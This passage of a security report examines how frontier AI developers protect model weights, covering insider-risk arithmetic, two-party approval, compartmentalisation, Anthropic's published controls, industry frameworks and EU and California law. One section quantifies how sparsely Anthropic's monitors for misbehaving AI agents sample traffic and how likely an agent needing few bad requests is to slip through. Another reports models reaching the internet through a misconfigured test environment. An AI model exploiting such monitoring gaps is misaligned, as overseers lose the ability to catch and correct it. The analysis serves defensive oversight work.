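| Any two of 100 people, but five of them are administrators who can switch the rule off | 0.92% |
| Any two of 100 people, but approvers accept half of all requests without reading them | 5.0% |

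A two-person rule and a short list of people with access to the weights reinforce each other. Cutting the list from 100 people to 20 lowers the insider risk to about a fifth if one person can act alone, but to about a twenty-fifth if two must collude.

The last two rows show how easily a developer can lose the benefit of requiring a second person. An administrator who can edit the rule can remove that requirement, or create a second account and approve their own request. Changes to the rule should therefore need two people, and so should emergency access, which many companies leave to a single engineer so that someone can fix an outage at any hour. Careless approval does even more damage. The 5% in the table assumes only one attempt, but a compromised employee can try again on a day when the approver is busier.

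The calculation also assumes that compromises are independent. An intelligence service that has recruited one member of a team can learn from that person who the others are and which of them need money. A manager can pressure a junior colleague to approve something. Malware on every company laptop could steal both people's credentials, regardless of how many people are on the list. Choosing an approver from another team, with a different manager, reduces some of this risk. AI agents now have staff-like access at developers such as Anthropic, and a second copy of the same model makes a poor approver because it probably has the same faults as the first.

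None of these controls would have prevented the LLaMA or Mistral leaks. Once a developer has handed over the weights file, the recipient can copy it without permission, whereas the contractors who misused a vendor's key in April 2026 could not.

### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

A developer that rents computers also has to decide whether the cloud company's employees count as insiders. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public set of safety commitments, defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has permanent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. The definition mattered because Anthropic's promise to protect its weights well against most attackers excluded sophisticated insiders.

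In a dispute on the forum LessWrong, a critic pointed out that data-centre executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft have access to machines that process Anthropic's model weights. Anthropic's promise to protect the weights excluded sophisticated insiders. If that category included these executives, the promise didn't cover perhaps hundreds of people at other companies, some with a commercial motive for theft. Otherwise, Anthropic had promised to stop them, and the critic doubted that it could.

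An Anthropic employee replied that he had taken the term to mean people authorised to access the weights themselves. He had asked around but was still not sure why the policy used broader wording. On his reading, the promise covered a partner's staff who could physically reach the machines but were not authorised to read the weights, and his impression was that Anthropic was "highly protected" against them. He added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' security. He also said that excluding a group from the promise did not mean Anthropic would ignore a theft by a member of that group.

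Another participant defended the cloud companies. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps when it reviewed the design. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking such protections. The TEE.fail attack supports that general point, though large data centres are hard to enter.

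The critic's reading is closer to the wording, since a server that runs a model processes its weights, but the employee's is better for security because it leaves fewer people outside the promise, if Anthropic can keep it. If 300 people at partner companies could also reach the weights, each with the same 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one compromised person would rise from 9.5% to 33%. Two-party authorisation might not help, because someone who can read a machine's memory directly doesn't need the developer's software to approve the request.

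### Discrimination by nationality

The men in the Google and OpenAI cases are both foreign nationals, and a nervous developer might respond by denying foreigners access to its weights. There is a serious argument for caution, because a government can threaten people whose relatives live under its control, and Anthropic warned in its filing that state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they join.

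Excluding people by nationality is a crude control, even if foreign nationals are more likely to be compromised. Suppose foreign nationals make up half of the 100 authorised people and are twice as likely as the others to be compromised. Excluding them would lower the risk from 9.5% to about 3.3%, but the developer would lose half of its specialists. Two-party authorisation would lower the risk to 0.46% and treat everyone alike. US law also generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with an exception for jobs that require a security clearance.

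Suspicion based on nationality can also go beyond the evidence. Prosecutors presented Ding as stealing for China's government, but the judge found they had not proved it. In the OpenAI case, the FBI highlighted the engineer's Saudi nationality when it announced the arrest. His lawyer asked the public not to jump to conclusions because of his client's origins, "despite many years spent living, studying, and raising his family here". Frontier developers employ many immigrants, and people who feel their employer suspects them have less reason to stay, or to report a strange approach from someone in their home country.

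### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, the day of the arrest, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. No public information connects them to the recorder. OpenAI said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not give details.

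The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

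Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule in good faith while doing useful safety work. Neither account mentions model weights.

The researchers also feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. That would hurt security too, because employees are often the first to notice that a control doesn't work. An engineer who finds that half the company can read a model's weights has to feel safe reporting it, perhaps to an outside evaluator if managers ignore the problem.

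A developer can avoid much of the conflict between insider-risk controls and whistleblowing by keeping its strictest controls for the weights. Requiring a second person to approve copying the weights doesn't silence anyone, because nobody needs a copy to warn that a model is dangerous. Rules about sensitive information are harder to write, because useful warnings often include such information. Staff need to know in advance which evaluators they may speak to and what they may share, and someone outside their management should review any dismissal for breaking those rules.

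## How the three protections compare, and how far developers apply them

Device keys, compartmentalisation and insider-risk controls deal with different failures, so a developer needs all three. The table compares them against the four kinds of failure in the earlier incidents: a shared secret, a central issuer, a common supplier and an insider. The last column uses the scale that Nevo and colleagues proposed for RAND.

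| Protection | Failure it addresses | Prevents, limits or reveals a loss | What it still depends on | Cost | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate device keys and confidential computing | Shared secret; insiders who run the machines | Prevents some theft from memory; limits a leaked key to one device | Chip maker, firmware, key service, physical security | Slower answers, suitable chips, a key service that is hard to build | SL4 and SL5 |
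| Compartmentalisation | Common supplier; central issuer, in part | Prevents theft over closed routes; slows it over open ones | Login system, administrators, a complete list of copies | Almost nothing for deleting copies; years for an isolated building | SL3 for fewer copies; SL5 for isolated networks |
| Insider-risk controls | Insider; stolen password | Vetting and two-party authorisation prevent some thefts; monitoring reveals others | Login system, administrators, attentive approvers | Little money, but staff time, privacy and trust | SL3 and above |

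The three protections in the table do the least to protect the central issuer. An intruder who can forge logins can pass as an employee, both on the network and under the two-person rule. Compartmentalisation helps a little, because the intruder still needs a permitted route to the weights. The Storm-0558 investigators recommended better remedies, such as changing signing keys automatically and checking every token against a record of those issued. The three protections do not require either measure.

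Confidential computing is the only one of the three that protects weights in use from the people who run the machine, so it is the most useful for copies on a cloud partner's servers, where the developer can't vet the staff or redesign the network. It reportedly adds a delay of 10–20%. If that reduced capacity in proportion, a service with 10,000 accelerators would need another 1,000 to 2,000. At an illustrative $30,000 each, they would cost $30 million to $60 million, before electricity and buildings.

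Two-party authorisation is cheap by comparison. A hundred requests a day at five minutes each take about eight hours of approvers' time, or one full-time job. The cost of compartmentalisation depends almost entirely on how far the developer takes it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development and massive investment. It argues that companies have poor incentives to do this, since each would pay for a benefit that everyone shares.

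### What all three rely on

All three protections usually depend on the same login system. With a two-person rule and 100 people who had access to the weights, the earlier example gave an insider risk of about 0.46% a year. Now add a 1% chance that an intruder takes over the login system and can pose as any two employees. The total becomes

1 − (1 − 0.0046) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.5%

More than two-thirds of the risk now comes from the login system. Cutting the staff list to 20 people would remove nearly all of the insider risk, but the total risk would fall only to about 1%. These figures are illustrative, but the same pattern would hold for any realistic ones, because improving the staff list doesn't reduce the risk from the login system.

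The same intruder could also pose as the administrators who open routes between network segments and change the key service's list of approved machines. That would defeat the other two protections, so the developer effectively has only one.

A developer can partly separate these protections. Approvers could sign each request with a key on a small hardware device they carry, and the key service could check those signatures itself instead of relying on the login system to identify the approvers. A forged login would then not be enough to approve a request. A hardware egress limit is even less dependent on the login system, because it measures how much data leaves, regardless of who sends it. It would keep working after the login system had failed, though the decryption key is so short that it could still get out.

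Administrators are the next common weakness, since companies often have one small team run the login system, the network and the key service. If five people can each change all three systems, and each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the risk is about 0.5% a year. With three separate teams of five, a thief would need to compromise one person from each, and the formula gives a chance of about one in eight million. That figure is too low, because the three teams probably use the same laptops and the same recruiters could approach all of them. Separating the teams would still reduce the risk, and it requires no new technology.

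All three protections also depend on the hardware maker, but confidential computing depends on it most. A leak of the maker's root key could defeat confidential computing outright, while a two-person rule or a network barrier fails only if the attacker also gets onto the servers that enforce it. A flaw in those servers' firmware could give the attacker that access, particularly if the developer bought all the servers from one supplier. Running the key service on a different make of machine from the one that holds the weights would reduce this risk, but the security team would then have to understand a second product.

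### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's risk reports give the most detailed public account of the protections a frontier developer has in place. In February 2026, Anthropic said its programme aimed to protect the weights of its more capable models against most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It applied these protections to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but did not require them for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

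Four of the ten controls strengthen the login system. One limits logins to approved devices, and another limits sensitive operations to approved network locations. A third has staff use hardware security keys, which work only on the genuine site, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful. The fourth makes users of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour.

Another three are forms of compartmentalisation: egress limits, barriers between networks, and a block on writing weights to outside cloud storage. Two deal with insiders. One requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and the other collects activity records in one place, where software checks them for anything unusual. The last control lets only approved software run on employees' devices.

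The ten reinforce one another. An intruder who steals a privileged session has at most an hour before it expires. On the fast connection in the earlier example, that is enough time to copy a two-terabyte model twice. If transfers are capped at 10 megabytes a second, the intruder can copy only 36 gigabytes in that hour, less than 2% of the file. Copying all of it would take more than fifty stolen sessions, and each theft would be another opportunity to detect the intruder through monitoring.

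Anthropic's ten published controls include neither confidential computing nor a separate key for each device. Anthropic describes the ten only as "notable", so it may use others, and it helped write the confidential-computing design that Pattern Labs published. Still, the list consists mostly of measures that a company can adopt without waiting for a chip maker, as the costs in the table would suggest.

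Outsiders can't tell how well the controls work. The February report doesn't say how high the egress cap is or how many people can approve a request, and part of its description of two-party approval is redacted. The August report lists the same ten controls, and according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, it redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six. There is a good reason for this, since a published list of exceptions would help an attacker. But readers can't tell whether two-party approval is one of the six controls with limitations.

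The February report does contain some evidence about how busy people approve requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, usually asks its user before running a command that isn't on an approved list. Anthropic found this review "weak against even simple attempts" to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because almost nothing that users see is malicious and they stop paying attention. Most users also approved code changes automatically. Requests to copy weights are much rarer, so approvers may read them more carefully, but a developer should test this with fake requests.

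Monitoring has similar gaps. Anthropic's monitors for misbehaving AI agents checked all of some kinds of internal traffic and as little as 0.02% of others, according to the August commentary. A monitor that samples 0.2% of requests, one of the rates in the report, and recognises every bad request it samples would have a one in 500 chance of catching an agent that needs only one bad request. The chance rises to about 18% if the agent needs a hundred. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed.

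### What the stronger controls cost Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April. Mythos had become a likely target for well-resourced attackers, and the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old configurations and some services shared by several teams.

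To do this, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left their work on training, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent three months on this, their work would total nearly 40 years of one engineer's time, which is one of the few public indications of how much work it takes to tighten these controls at a company already in full operation.

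In February, Anthropic had already listed network barriers and egress limits among its controls. Two months later, it still needed a large project to cut standing access and block outgoing traffic by default. Both can be true because a company can have a control on some systems and not yet on others. This is a reason to read any developer's list as a list of controls that exist somewhere in the company.

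The same post acknowledges that tests of the models' hacking skills had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When an outside company misconfigured that environment, the models reached the internet. Anthropic said that its internal security was not involved in those incidents. Even so, its testing had a single point of failure, although the company had thought carefully about layered defences for its weights.

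### Attackers outside the promise

Anthropic's February report excluded three groups from its promise to protect the weights: state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic wrote that defending against such insiders and states would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The August report again excluded sophisticated insiders and states that chain together previously unknown flaws, and added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could currently stop them.

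The two-person rule and the egress limits apply to spies as much as to criminals, even though Anthropic's promise excludes spies. But the exclusions mean that, by Anthropic's own account, its promise falls short of RAND's SL3 in at least one respect. SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, but Anthropic counts those with lasting access to the systems that process weights as sophisticated insiders, who are out of scope.

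It also falls short of what the company recommends to others. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a detailed commentary on the August report, summarises the industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. One is that theft of weights should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. thezvi was glad that Anthropic had published so much, but thought its precautions inadequate now that the company has an internal model stronger than anything it sells.

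It would be too harsh to treat the admission as the main problem.

If a developer names the attackers it can't stop, customers and governments can plan for them. Developers that don't disclose this may be no safer.

### What other developers promise

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks, which set out what each company will do as its models become more dangerous. The 2025 versions differ considerably in how precisely they address weight security.

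Google DeepMind's framework used RAND's scale most directly. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations were for the whole industry, because one company's security achieves little if a thief can take an equally capable model from a rival. The SL4 recommendation was the clearest statement about state attackers in the four frameworks, but no model at the time could automate AI research.

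OpenAI's framework required stronger security for models that reached its "High" capability level. It listed types of controls, including layered defences, access management and outside audits, without tying them to a RAND level. xAI stated that its security was good enough to prevent theft by a motivated non-state attacker, which is close to Anthropic's aim and also excludes attacks by governments. For its most dangerous category of model, Meta promised to restrict access to a small number of experts and to guard against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The last condition weakens the promise considerably, since Meta decides what is practicable.

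In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would still have scored only 52%. These grades can't be used to tell whose weights would be easiest to steal, because they cover risk management in general and assess a company's written framework rather than its actual security.

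### The Financial Times report of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters' summary, carried by the *Jerusalem Post*, attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a fuller account of the newspaper's story, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's security. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this was well below what they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the companies' warnings about AI and their spending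 on security. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

Anthropic disputed the story's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, since outsiders cannot see many of the facts that decide a RAND level, such as who can change the key service's rules. But a lack of access can make a rating too generous as easily as too harsh, because assessors may miss both good controls and forgotten routes like the contractors' platform that Anthropic itself overlooked.

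Neither side places Anthropic at SL4, since the company already conceded in its August report that it can't reliably stop the most capable states. They disagree only about whether it fully reaches SL3. This matters because a company slightly below SL3 can't be confident of stopping even leading criminal groups.

Other sources give similar ratings. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts frontier companies' security at broadly SL3, and the Effective Altruism Forum summary puts most of them at SL2 or SL3. These ratings may rest on the same few conversations, so they are weaker evidence than three separate inspections would be. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. As with Cathedral and Anthropic, getting into the company does not mean reaching its weights,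 but the break-in makes it harder to believe that only a government could get in.

Rosen's proposed remedies overlap with the protections in the table. Mehta reports that Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, strengthen control over their suppliers and restrict what employees can access. She accepts that this could slow their model development. She also wants the US government to give them classified assessments of the threat and specialist help. That would help because a company can't easily judge how much to spend on stopping an attacker whose methods are secret.

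### What the law requires, and who can check

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models and the computers that hold them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet this duty. A company that signs it must state which kinds of attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders.

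The code recommends measures from all three protections, including a register of every place that stores a model's weights, confidential computing where appropriate, and background checks on staff with access. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same purpose. It must also report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning about it.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance and can demand documents, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it. METR (2025) has published an example framework that any developer may copy, drawn mainly from that chapter. This should help smaller companies,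 but it also means a regulator can't learn much from a framework's wording and will have to look at the systems behind it.

California's SB 53, also passed in 2025, requires less. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by people inside or outside the company. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, and a company may redact details to protect its security or trade secrets. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the law protects employees who report certain dangers.

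SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, but surprisingly, theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied a model and only kept it, the theft would not meet that part of the definition. The European rule suits weights much better, because the theft is the irreversible step and any injury may come years later.

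Neither law provides for routine inspections of data centres. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk report, but thezvi noted that it had not done so in August. On the day the *Financial Times* story appeared, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to The Jerusalem Post. He was speaking about models' capabilities and safety measures, but if that access extended to the controls on the weights, it would also answer the company's objection to RAND's assessment.
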